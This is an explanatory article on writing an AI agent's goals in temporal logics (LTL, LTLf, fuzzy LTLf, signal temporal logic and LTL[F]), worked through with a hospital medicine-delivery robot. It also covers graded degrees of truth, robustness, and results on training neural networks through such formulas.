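# Stating an AI Agent's Goals in Temporal and Fuzzy Logic and Judging Them in Context

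## How a goal becomes a logical formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. Computer scientists first used it to state what a program must and must not do while it runs. Artificial intelligence researchers later used it to write down the goals of agents, which are programs and robots that choose their own actions. A goal written this way is a formula that is either true or false of a given record of what happened, though some versions of the logic give a degree of truth instead.

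Take a robot that carries medicine around a hospital. It has to get a packet from the pharmacy to a ward, and it must not come too close to anyone on the way. A first attempt at the goal is

`F delivered ∧ G ¬close`

where F stands for "eventually" (or "finally"), G for "always" (or "globally"), ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". In words: at some moment the packet is in the ward, and at every moment the robot is a proper distance from people. The formula is already a little stricter than the sentence it came from. The sentence was about the way to the ward, while the G also covers the way back.

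### From the hospital to a trace

The words `delivered` and `close` are predicates, also known as atomic propositions. A predicate is a basic statement about one moment, and the logic can't break it into smaller parts. The labelling function is the rule or sensor that decides which predicates hold in each state of the world. A state of the hospital might include the robot's position, everyone else's position, the battery charge and the contents of every drawer on the ward, and the labelling function reduces all of that to a short list of true predicates.

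Suppose `delivered` holds when the packet lies in the ward's medicine drawer, and `close` holds when the nearest person is less than half a metre away. Then a person at 49 centimetres and a person at 2 centimetres get the same label, and for the purposes of the formula the two situations are identical. (A sensor can also get the label wrong, which is a separate problem.)

As the robot acts, the world passes through a series of states, and the labels of those states, in order, form a trace. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training neural networks with temporal rules, defines a trace of length n as a list of n functions, one per instant. Each function assigns 0 (false) or 1 (true) to every predicate. Somebody has to choose how much time an instant covers. If the robot logs its state every two seconds and brushes past a patient between two entries, `close`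 is false throughout the trace.

### The truth conditions

The standard language for formulas about traces is linear temporal logic, LTL. It is "linear" because a trace is a single line of events with no alternatives branching off it. The courier's shift comes to an end, so the version that fits it best is LTLf, the same language read over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build it from predicates, "not", "and", and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Each clause fixes when a formula is true at instant i of a trace:

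- A predicate p is true at i when the label of instant i includes p.
- ¬φ is true at i when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i when both parts are.
- X φ is true at i when i is not the last instant and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i when ψ is true at some instant j, where j is i itself or a later instant of the trace, and φ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at instant 0. `F φ` is short for `true U φ`, and `G φ` is short for `¬F ¬φ`, which means φ is never false. Both operators include the present moment, so `F delivered` is already true if the packet is in the drawer now.

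X φ is false at the last instant, whatever φ is, because there is no next instant. Suppose the hospital adds the rule `G (close → X stopped)`, where → means "if … then". Under this rule, whenever the robot gets too close, it must be standing still one instant later. If somebody steps in front of the robot at the last instant of the shift, the rule is broken even if the robot brakes immediately. Andreoni and colleagues list a second operator, weak next, which is true at the last instant by default, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between the two.

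### Two runs of the same robot

In two example runs of five instants each, the robot starts at the pharmacy, goes along a corridor, crosses the lift lobby, puts the packet in the drawer at instant 3 and heads back. By instant 4, a nurse has taken the packet out. In the quiet run, the robot meets nobody. In the visitor run, the lift doors open at instant 2 and a visitor steps out beside the robot.

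| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | pharmacy | corridor | lift lobby | ward | corridor |
| `delivered` (both runs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `F delivered` (both runs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `close`, quiet run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `G ¬close`, quiet run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| whole formula, quiet run | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `close`, visitor run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `G ¬close`, visitor run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
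| whole formula, visitor run | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Such a table is easiest to fill in from right to left. `F delivered` is true at an instant if `delivered` is true there or `F delivered` is true one instant later. At instant 4 the drawer is empty and nothing follows, so the value is 0. At instant 3 the packet is in the drawer, so the value is 1 there and at instants 2, 1 and 0. `G ¬close` is true at an instant only if `close` is false there and `G ¬close` is true one instant later. In the visitor run, its value is 1 at instants 4 and 3, and 0 at instant 2 and every earlier instant.

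Only the value at instant 0 counts, so the quiet run satisfies the formula and the visitor run does not. The 0 at the end of the quiet run, after the nurse empties the drawer, does not change this, because F requires its condition to hold at only one instant. The 1 at instant 3 of the visitor run is more awkward, because the same robot on the same errand would have passed if the log had begun at the ward door. The robot made exactly the same movements in both runs, and the results differ only because of a visitor and a lift.

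The formula `¬close U delivered`, which uses the until operator, is nearer to the original request. It is true when the packet reaches the ward and the robot keeps its distance until then. The visitor run fails this formula too, because `delivered` holds only at instant 3 and `close` holds at instant 2. If the visitor had appeared at instant 4 instead, the until formula would be true and `G ¬close` would be false. The hospital has to decide which of the two formulas it meant.

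### When the trace never ends

A courier's shift has a last instant, but an operating system or a thermostat effectively runs forever. The original LTL is for systems like these and uses infinite traces. Its clauses are the same, except that they don't mention a last instant. X φ therefore never fails for lack of a next instant, and `F delivered` can remain undecided indefinitely, because the packet might still arrive however late the robot is.

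The larger change is to combinations of F and G, such as `G F at_pharmacy`. On an infinite trace, this formula means that the robot keeps returning to the pharmacy forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the robot is at the pharmacy at the last instant. `F at_pharmacy` must hold at every instant, including the last, when no later visit is possible, so the robot must be at the pharmacy at that point. Conversely, if the robot is there at the end, every earlier instant has a visit ahead of it. A robot that visits the pharmacy forty times but ends its shift elsewhere therefore fails, while one that arrives only at the last instant passes.

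On an infinite trace, `F G at_pharmacy` means that from some moment on the robot never leaves the pharmacy, but on a finite trace it means only that the robot is there at the last step.

De Giacomo and Vardi also show how to translate an LTLf formula into LTL. The translation adds a predicate, Tail, which is true while the real run lasts and false forever afterwards, and rewrites each X and U so that it applies only to instants where Tail holds. Techniques for LTL therefore carry over to LTLf. Deciding whether any trace could satisfy a given formula is PSPACE-complete in both logics. The memory required grows modestly with the length of the formula, but known methods can take exponential time.

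LTLf cannot express some simple conditions. For example, no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of instants, although a regular expression, the pattern notation used in text search, can describe them easily. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer language, LDLf, that includes regular expressions and keeps the decision problem in the same complexity class. LTLf is usually enough for a courier robot.

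### Kinds of goal

A formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, use this division to organize the types of goal that had accumulated in agent research. On their account, a goal picks out the courses of events that the agent prefers. In principle any property of traces could serve as a goal, but a few kinds come up constantly.

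| Kind of goal | Formula | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | `F delivered` | The packet gets to the ward at some point |
| Maintenance | `G ¬close` | The robot keeps its distance throughout |
| Response | `G (call → F at_ward)` | After every call from the ward, the robot gets there |
| Ordering | `(¬delivered U scanned) ∨ G ¬delivered` | No delivery before a scan of the packet |

The response and ordering formulas follow templates from DECLARE, a language for describing business processes that Andreoni and colleagues use in their experiments. One visit can satisfy the response goal for ten calls if it comes after the last of them, and a visit six hours late satisfies the goal as fully as a prompt one. The part of the ordering goal after the "or" (∨) covers runs with no delivery. Without it the formula would be `¬delivered U scanned`, which is false of any run that contains no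 scan, even if the robot never left its charging dock.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a further type, the reactive maintenance goal: the agent waits for something to go wrong and then puts it right. They write it `G (¬φ → F φ)`. For the courier φ might be `charged`, so that whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually has a full one again. On infinite traces this is a sensible goal. On finite traces it runs into the collapse described above. If `charged` already holds, `F charged` holds trivially, so the formula is equivalent to `G F charged`, and on a finite trace that comes down to a full battery at the last instant. The response goal escapes because `call` and `at_ward` are different predicates.

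They also separate goals about states, such as "have the packet in the drawer", from goals about actions, such as "carry out the handover procedure". The formula for an action goal is F applied to a predicate that holds just after the agent has performed the action. Goals can also be about information. An agent that wants to know whether the ward fridge is working has a formula of the form "eventually I believe that it is, or I believe that it is not", which requires a logic with an extra operator for belief.

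The distinction between safety and liveness applies across all these types. A safety property, such as `G ¬close`, rules out something bad, and a run that breaks it does so at a definite moment that nothing later can repair. A liveness property requires something good, and however badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still fulfil it. `F delivered` and the response goal are examples. A monitor can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the robot gets too close, but it can never report partway through an open-ended run that the delivery has failed. On finite traces, every goal is either met or failed by the last instant, so De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word there.

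The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, who borrowed them from Petri nets, a notation for processes that run side by side. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness and proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The courier's goal already has this form, with `G ¬close` as the safety property and `F delivered` as the liveness property. The until version, `¬close U delivered`, has to be split into the safety property "no closeness before delivery" and the liveness property `F delivered`.

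### From programs to agents

The use of temporal logic in computer science goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Most earlier work on proving programs correct dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. Pnueli wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, which are meant to keep running, and argued that nearly every property one would want to prove is a form of either invariance or eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout a run. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later.

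Pnueli borrowed the notation from the logic of grammatical tense, with F and G as the two basic operators, and wrote the correct response to a request as `G (p → F q)`, the same form as the courier's response goal. Pnueli listed robot-control programs among the systems the approach should suit, but set aside the question of how fast a response comes, whether within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. In *Temporal Logic*, Lamport (2010) recalls expecting "yet another of the useless formalisms" but attending a Stanford seminar on it anyway, and later counting that decision among the best.

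The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than beliefs and desires, because a person who intends something is committed to it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, expressed this idea in logic by defining when an agent may drop a goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates the definitions. An agent has an achievement goal φ when it believes φ is not true now and has chosen that φ be true later. The goal is persistent if the agent will not drop it until it believes either that φ has become true or that it never will.

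Munindar Singh pointed out that the definitions had odd consequences. Since an agent must believe that its goal is still unfulfilled, it could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, such as pressing a lift button. Worse, under the theory's assumptions, an agent could hold a persistent goal, do nothing about it, and still have it come true. Creel and colleagues repair the theory by tying each action to an expected outcome and ruling out endless procrastination.

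*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents an agent's possible futures as a tree instead of a single line. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. An agent's goals are those desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve. An agent can want a tooth filled, believe that the filling will inevitably bring pain, and still not have pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe an air-traffic management system built from such agents, which was then being tested at Sydney airport.

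Programming languages for agents lagged behind the logics, because in most of them a "goal" was a plan, a list of actions to carry out. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues call this a goal-to-do and contrast it with a goal-to-be, which describes the state to reach and leaves the actions open. Their language, GOAL, gives each agent a store of beliefs and a store of goals, and an agent cannot keep a goal it already believes to be true. (They too write G, but in GOAL it means "is a goal of the agent", not "always".) The stored goals contain no temporal operators, and each is implicitly something to achieve at some time.

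A GOAL agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema without breaching Rao and Georgeff's consistency requirement, because it can achieve them at different times. In temporal notation, the two goals are `F home ∧ F cinema`, which is easy to satisfy. They would conflict only if the agent had to be in both places at once, which is written `F (home ∧ cinema)`.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues add one qualification that the logic by itself cannot express. To them a goal is something the agent puts effort into bringing about, whereas a formula that an engineer uses to check a program is merely a specification. The truth conditions are the same in either case.

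### Formulas, rewards and verdicts

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent its goal as a reward function, a rule that produces a number at each step. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted. Say the courier gets 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each instant spent too close to someone, and each step of delay shrinks these amounts by a tenth. Squeezing past a visitor at step 2 and delivering at step 3 earns 7.29 − 0.81 = 6.48, while waiting for the visitor to move on and delivering at step 6 earns about 5.31, so the courier squeezes past. The formula `F delivered ∧ G ¬close` gives the opposite ranking, because waiting satisfies it and squeezing past does not, however much time that saves. A penalty above about 2.4 would make waiting score higher here, but a longer wait would need a bigger penalty, so the right number depends on the building and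 the people in it. However, the formula is equally false after one moment of closeness or fifty, so it gives an agent that has already slipped once no guidance about the rest of the shift.

Judging a robot requires a context and a success criterion as well as a formula. The formula applies to traces, and a trace depends on both the robot's strategy and its context. A strategy is a rule that picks the robot's next action from what has happened so far. The context is everything outside the robot that affects the outcome, including the corridors, the other people and machines, the sensors and the starting point. One strategy in one context can produce many traces. Suppose the visitor steps out of the lift in one run out of twenty, and the formula holds in every run except that one. The robot fails if the formula must hold in every possible run, but passes if it must hold with a probability of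 at least 90 per cent, because it holds with a probability of 95 per cent. If the robot only has to do as well as any strategy could in that building, the verdict depends on whether a robot that waited short of the lobby until the lift doors had closed would do better.

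## Degrees of satisfaction in fuzzy and quantitative logics

The predicate `close` is either true or false, so it doesn't distinguish between near and very near. Fuzzy logic allows such distinctions by letting a predicate take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the hospital replaces `¬close` with a predicate `safe`, whose value is 0 when the nearest person is at most 0.5 metres away, 1 when they are at least 1.5 metres away, and rises linearly in between. At 1.2 metres, `safe` is true to degree 0.7. This value measures how safe the distance is, not how uncertain the robot is about the distance, which it may know exactly.

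### Three ways to combine degrees

Ordinary truth tables define "and" and "or" only for true and false, so predicates with degrees need new rules. If `safe` is 0.7 now and 0.5 a moment later, for example, the tables don't give the degree to which `safe` holds at both moments. Andreoni and colleagues define fuzzy LTLf, a version of LTLf with graded predicates, under three sets of rules.

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
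|---|---|---|---|
| `a ∧ b` | min(a, b) | a · b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| `a ∨ b` | max(a, b) | a + b − a · b | min(1, a + b) |
| `¬a` | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |

In all three, `a → b` is short for `¬a ∨ b`. (Logicians usually give Gödel logic a different negation. The version here is closer to what they call Zadeh logic.)

The temporal operators then follow from "and" and "or", working backwards from the end of the trace:

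- The value of `F φ` at instant i is (φ at i) ∨ (`F φ` at i + 1).
- The value of `G φ` at i is (φ at i) ∧ (`G φ` at i + 1).
- The value of `φ U ψ` at i is (ψ at i) ∨ ((φ at i) ∧ (`φ U ψ` at i + 1)).

At the last instant there is no next value, so F and U use 0 in its place and G uses 1. If every predicate is 0 or 1, all three semantics give the same values as ordinary LTLf.

Suppose the courier records clearances of 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.4 metres on a short walk.

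| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| `safe` | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| `G safe`, Gödel | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| `G safe`, Product | **0.315** | 0.315 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| `G safe`, Łukasiewicz | **0.1** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under Gödel semantics, the walk's score is its lowest reading, 0.5. Product semantics multiplies the readings, so each one below 1 lowers the score proportionally. Łukasiewicz semantics subtracts the total shortfall from 1. The four readings fall short of 1 by 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, which adds up to 0.9 and leaves a score of 0.1. In their experiments, Andreoni and colleagues count a formula as satisfied when its value is at least 0.5. By that standard, the walk just passes under Gödel semantics and fails under the other two, although nobody was ever within half a metre of the robot.

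If the packet reaches the drawer at instant 3, the until formula `safe U delivered` scores 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 on the same walk. The last two scores are higher than for `G safe` because they leave out the 0.9 reading at instant 3.

Łukasiewicz semantics is sometimes more lenient than Gödel or Product semantics. For example, the response goal `G (call → F at_ward)` can be scored on three instants where `call` has the degrees 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 and `at_ward` has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The goal scores 0.7 under Gödel semantics, about 0.78 under Product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. The operator F joins the degrees of `at_ward` at the current and later instants with "or". The Łukasiewicz "or" adds these degrees, up to a maximum of 1, just as its "and" adds shortfalls.

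### Long runs and near misses

The length of the chain matters a great deal. Suppose the courier follows a patient down a corridor at a steady distance of 1.4 metres for forty seconds and logs its clearance every two seconds, giving twenty readings that each satisfy `safe` to degree 0.9. `G safe` is then 0.9 under Gödel semantics, 0.9²⁰ or about 0.12 under Product, and 0 under Łukasiewicz, where the value reaches 0 after only ten such readings.

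If the robot logs every twenty seconds instead, there are two readings and the scores are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.5, the robot passes under all three semantics with the slow log but only under Gödel semantics with the fast one, even though it walked the same corridor at the same distance in both cases.

The falling Product score would make sense if 0.9 were the chance of getting through one reading without an accident, independently of the others, because twenty readings would then be more dangerous than two. But 0.9 would have to refer to a fixed length of time, and the hospital would have to change it whenever it changed the logging rate. The clearance scale is not tied to a length of time or adjusted for the logging rate. Repeated readings do not change the Gödel score, although a slow log can still miss a close pass between two entries under any of the three.

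F has the mirror-image problem. Say `delivered` has degree 0.3 when the packet is lying on the counter under the medicine drawer. The robot leaves it there for four instants and the shift ends. `F delivered` comes out as

- 0.3 under Gödel semantics, the best single moment;
- 1 − 0.7⁴, about 0.76, under Product;
- 1 under Łukasiewicz, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 1.

Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the packet on the counter therefore gets the same score as a packet in the drawer, so a robot that maximizes this score has no reason to open the drawer. Under Product semantics, opening the drawer still raises the score, but by less with every instant the packet spends on the counter.

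### Which rewritings survive

Engineers often rewrite formulas into equivalent ones that are easier to read or compute, but in fuzzy LTLf some of these rewritings change the score. The first, second, fourth and fifth rows below come from Andreoni and colleagues' proofs, and the other three follow directly from the rules for "and" and "or".

| Classical equivalence | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
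|---|---|---|---|
| `¬(a ∧ b)` = `¬a ∨ ¬b` | yes | yes | yes |
| `F φ` = `true U φ`, and `G φ` = `¬F ¬φ` | yes | yes | yes |
| `a ∧ b` = `b ∧ a` | yes | yes | yes |
| `a ∧ (b ∨ c)` = `(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c)` | yes | no | no |
| `φ W ψ` = `(φ U ψ) ∨ G φ` | yes | no | no |
| `a ∧ a` = `a` | yes | no | no |
| `a ∨ ¬a` = `true` | no | no | yes |

The formula `φ W ψ` ("weak until") means that φ holds until ψ does, or throughout if ψ never holds. The courier's ordering goal, `(¬delivered U scanned) ∨ G ¬delivered`, is `¬delivered W scanned` written with U and G. In fuzzy LTLf, W also has its own recursive rule, which is the same as the rule for U except that it uses 1 for the missing value at the end.

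Andreoni and colleagues give a two-instant trace on which the two versions differ. In the courier's terms, `¬delivered` has degrees 0.5 and 0.4, and `scanned` has 0.6 and 0.7. Under Product semantics, the W version scores 0.764 and the longer version 0.792, a difference few people would notice. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, they score 1 and 0.8, and under Gödel semantics, both score 0.6.

The problem comes from the fourth row. Proving the two versions equal requires distributing "and" over "or", which works only when they are minimum and maximum. Without distributivity, W has to be a basic operator with its own definition. Defining the related operator "release" by negating an until works in all three semantics, so it is safer than building release from W.

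Gödel semantics preserves the most temporal structure, but it oddly gives "delivered or not delivered" a degree of only 0.5 when `delivered` has degree 0.5. Product semantics gives it 0.75. Its probability would be 1, because one of the two must be the case, so Product values are not in general probabilities, even when the degrees of the predicates are.

### Training a network through the formula

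Andreoni and colleagues' experiments provide evidence against using Gödel semantics, at least for training neural networks, even though its equivalences make it seem like the natural choice.

Each network received sequences of images, three at every instant. The images were handwritten digits in half of the settings and items of clothing in the other half. The network turned each image into degrees for the predicates, and the fuzzy rules combined these into a value for the whole formula. The training data had only a yes or no label for each sequence, so the network had to learn to identify the individual images from these labels. The formulas joined one to four DECLARE patterns with "and", and each extra pattern added two more kinds of image. Each setting had 1,000 sequences of two to ten instants, a fifth of which were kept for testing, and was repeated ten times. The table gives the average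 percentage of correct answers.

| | Images, 2 kinds | Images, 4 kinds | Images, 6 kinds | Images, 8 kinds | Sequences, 8 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 96.0 |
| Gödel | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 87.7 |

With eight kinds of image, the Gödel network had learned very little, as its accuracy on single images was close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. It classified 86.2 per cent of whole sequences correctly, but a plain recurrent network with no formula got about 85 per cent right.

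Andreoni and colleagues explain the differences in terms of gradients. A network learns by adjusting each output in the direction that would have improved the final value, so an output that doesn't affect that value gets no correction. The Gödel score is a minimum, so on the courier's walk only a small change to the 0.5 reading affects it, whereas all four readings affect the Product score. The Łukasiewicz score of n readings is 0 unless their average exceeds (n − 1)/n. For twenty readings this threshold is 0.95, so the steady 0.9 in the corridor scored 0, and a small change to any one reading would not help. If readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one combination in n! scores above 0, or 1 in 24 for four readings.

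This explanation probably isn't complete. In another test, with four kinds of image and sequences of 200 instants, the Łukasiewicz network still recognized 81 per cent of images and the Gödel network 55 per cent, although the Łukasiewicz network should have done very badly according to the n! figure. One likely reason is that the formula in this test consisted of response patterns. Under Łukasiewicz semantics `F B` soon reaches 1, which makes most of the implications inside G fully true and raises the average. With eight kinds of image and a different formula, both networks performed close to chance at every length.

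The more common way to train through a temporal formula is to compile it first into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that tracks how much of the formula a trace has fulfilled so far. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Andreoni and colleagues compared direct evaluation under Product semantics with two automaton-based systems, FuzzyA and NeSyA, the second of which computes exact probabilities. Accuracy was about the same in most settings, but on the longest sequences with eight kinds of image, direct evaluation judged 94.7 per cent of sequences correctly, against 86.3 for FuzzyA and 92.9 for NeSyA. Direct evaluation took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, against 24 for FuzzyA and 33 for NeSyA, not counting the time to build the automaton. Gödel and Łukasiewicz semantics took under half a second,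 but their speed is of little use if the network learns nothing.

The tests used artificial sequences and formulas without deep nesting, so it is unclear how far the ranking carries over to messier tasks. The ranking also concerns only trainability. Product semantics gave the networks the most useful corrections, but this doesn't show that 0.315 is a fairer grade for the courier's walk than 0.5. If anything, the setting favoured Product, since a classifier's outputs behave more like probabilities than clearances do.

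### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A hospital engineer might reasonably object to converting metres into degrees of satisfaction. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, avoids this conversion by working in metres. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two differences between STL and LTL: STL formulas apply to signals, which are quantities that vary over continuous time, and STL operators have time limits. For example, `F[0,600] delivered` means that the delivery happens within 600 seconds.

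An STL predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold. For the courier, let μ be the clearance minus 0.5 metres. The predicate holds when μ ≥ 0. As well as a true-or-false verdict, each formula has a robustness:

- The robustness of a predicate is μ itself.
- For `¬φ` it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For `φ ∧ ψ` it is the smaller of the two.
- For `F φ` it is the largest value of φ in the time window, and for `G φ` the smallest.
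- For `φ U ψ`, take each moment in the window, find the smaller of ψ at that moment and the lowest value of φ up to it, and keep the best result.

On the walk above, the margin μ is 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, so "always at least half a metre away" has a robustness of 0.5 metres. Errors of less than half a metre, even in every reading, could not have changed the verdict. If the hospital had required 1.2 metres instead, the margins would be 0.3, 0, −0.2 and 0.2 metres, and the robustness would be −0.2 metres, which means the requirement would be violated.

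The 0.5 metres here and the 0.5 under Gödel semantics agree only because `safe` rises from 0 to 1 over one metre. If `safe` reached 1 at 2.5 metres instead, the Gödel score of the same walk would drop to 0.25, but the robustness would still be 0.5 metres. Robustness also has no fixed minimum or maximum, so four metres of clearance gives a margin of 3.5 metres, whereas `safe` stops at 1. This is an advantage when a formula deals with one quantity, but the minimum of a margin in metres and a margin in percentage points of battery charge means little without a common scale.

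*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) interprets the sign of the robustness in the usual way. A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the signal violates it. A value of 0 is inconclusive because the formula and its negation then have the same robustness. Under Tumova and colleagues' definition, a clearance of exactly half a metre satisfies the predicate, but you can't tell this from the robustness alone.

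Robustness is computed with minimum and maximum, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as Gödel semantics. Logging the same distance more often does not change the score, but a courier that passes one visitor at a metre and otherwise keeps well away scores the same as one that trails people at a metre all day. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares alternatives with different properties, which either replace the minimum and maximum or calculate the predicate's margin differently. Robustness can also be measured in time, as how far events can shift before the verdict changes. For example, a packet that arrives at 540 seconds under a 600-second limit has a minute to spare, which a margin in metres would not show.

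Tumova and colleagues note that it is generally decidable whether a system meets an LTL formula and whether a suitable strategy exists, but these problems are generally undecidable for the more expressive STL. Engineers who need time limits but not continuous quantities can use metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to ordinary true-or-false predicates. They can still use more of LTL's algorithms than they could with STL.

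### Writing the quality scale into the formula

In fuzzy LTLf the degrees come from the predicates, while in LTL[F] they can come from the formula. The F in the name is a set of functions chosen by the designer, not the "eventually" operator. Each function takes one or more values between 0 and 1 and returns another value in that range. Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, use two in particular: multiplication by a constant, which marks a way of satisfying the formula as second best, and the weighted average. "And", "or" and "not" are the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x, as in the Gödel column above.

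Their example concerns a system that receives requests and issues grants:

`G (req → (grant ⊕ X grant))`

Here ⊕ is a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the left and one third on the right. If every request gets an immediate grant that lasts two steps, the value is 1. If the grants come immediately but last one step, it is 2/3. If they come a step late, it is 1/3. Every predicate in the formula is either true or false, and the designer writes the ranking of the outcomes into the specification.

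For the courier, suppose the hospital would like a nurse to sign for the packet but regards the delivery itself as more important. Let ⊕ now put three quarters of the weight on the left. There are at least two ways to write the goal:

- `F (delivered ⊕ signed)`
- `(F delivered) ⊕ (F signed)`

In the quiet run, the packet is in the drawer only at instant 3. If the nurse signs at instant 4, the average is 0.75 at instant 3 and 0.25 at instant 4, so the first formula scores 0.75. The second scores 1 because it allows the two events to happen at different times. Where the average is placed in the formula matters as much as the more visible choice of weights.

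The plain response goal does not account for delay. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) separates how well a run satisfies a formula from how long it takes to do so, and adds operators for the second. With these operators, the value of an "eventually" formula falls as the wait grows. With a factor of 0.9 per instant, delivery at instant 3 is worth 0.729 and delivery at instant 6 about 0.531. These are the same discounts as in the reward example, but here they can apply to one part of a goal without affecting the rest.

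*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) adapts LTL[F] to finite traces. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) lets the predicates have degrees as well and extends the logic to the strategies of several agents.

*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) raises two objections to LTL[F]: designers have to supply the functions themselves, and nothing explains why the minimum is the right "and" for measuring quality. The second objection seems fair, and it applies to robustness too. The first is less damaging, because somebody at the hospital has to decide how much a missing signature matters, and others can at least read and dispute a weight of one quarter in a formula. But the resulting 0.75 has no meaning beyond that decision, so there is no reason to compare it with a 0.75 from somebody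 else's formula.

### Degree, probability, desire and progress

An agent may use several kinds of numbers between 0 and 1 at once, and they are easy to confuse. A value of 0.3 for `delivered` is a degree of truth if it means that three of the ten doses are in the drawer, and a probability if it means that a blurry camera image makes it 30 per cent likely that the whole packet is there. A clear look at the drawer should move the probability to 0 or 1, but it doesn't change the degree of truth.

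Degrees of satisfaction and probabilities can also be combined, since a degree may itself be uncertain. Almagor and Kupferman describe a controller that chooses when to replace an electric car's battery on a journey of k steps, each of which may or may not have a station. Replacing the battery early is wasteful, so replacing it at step t scores t/k, where the score is the degree of satisfaction. Passing every station without replacing it scores 0, while a journey with no stations scores 1. Suppose there are ten steps and each has a station with probability one half. A controller that replaces the battery at the first station never scores below 0.1 but averages only about 0.2. A controller that replaces it at the first station from step 5 onwards averages about 0.58 but has a 1.5 per cent chance of scoring 0. Which controller is better depends on the success criterion.

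The strength of a desire is another kind of degree. Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, add degrees to the belief-desire-intention model of agents. Their degrees of belief are probabilities. A degree of desire measures how satisfied the agent, or its user, would be if the formula came true. In their example, María is planning a holiday and wants to go to the mountains to degree 0.8 and to go rafting to degree 0.6.

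By their rules, the strength of a desire for φ is the lowest preference among all the situations in which φ is true. María therefore wants "mountains or rafting" only to degree 0.6, since she may get the one she likes less. "Mountains and rafting" rules out the less attractive situations, so its degree is at least 0.8, and María gives it 0.95. These degrees can't be Gödel degrees of truth or probabilities, because in both of those systems a conjunction never has a higher value than either of its parts.

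| Two values, 0.8 and 0.6 | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth (Gödel) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability | between 0.4 and 0.6 | between 0.8 and 1 |
| Strength of desire | at least 0.8 | 0.6 |

Casali and colleagues also record rejections separately from desires. María would rather not travel more than 1,000 kilometres, and her rejection has degree 0.7. She therefore both strongly desires and strongly rejects a faraway mountain resort, which their basic logic allows. Stricter versions require the two degrees to add up to no more than 1, or forbid desiring and rejecting the same thing at all.

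The degree of an intention depends on the benefit of the goal minus the cost of the plan, multiplied by the probability that the plan will achieve the goal. Suppose the courier can serve one of two wards, with benefit and cost on the same scale. Ward A has a benefit of 0.9, a cost of 0.3 and a probability of 0.8, which gives (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.48. Ward B has a benefit of 0.7, a cost of 0.1 and a probability of 0.95, which gives (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.57. The courier therefore intends to serve ward B, even though its desire to serve ward A is stronger.

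Progress, the last of the four numbers, measures how much of a job the agent has completed. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) describe a Mars rover that has to survey a canyon. The rover has picked out a target but has not yet examined it. The survey is 50 per cent complete if we count only the two conditions that define success. It is 33 per cent complete if we count every effect that the survey is certain to have, which adds positioning the rover's arm, and 20 per cent if we also count effects that depend on the choice of instrument.

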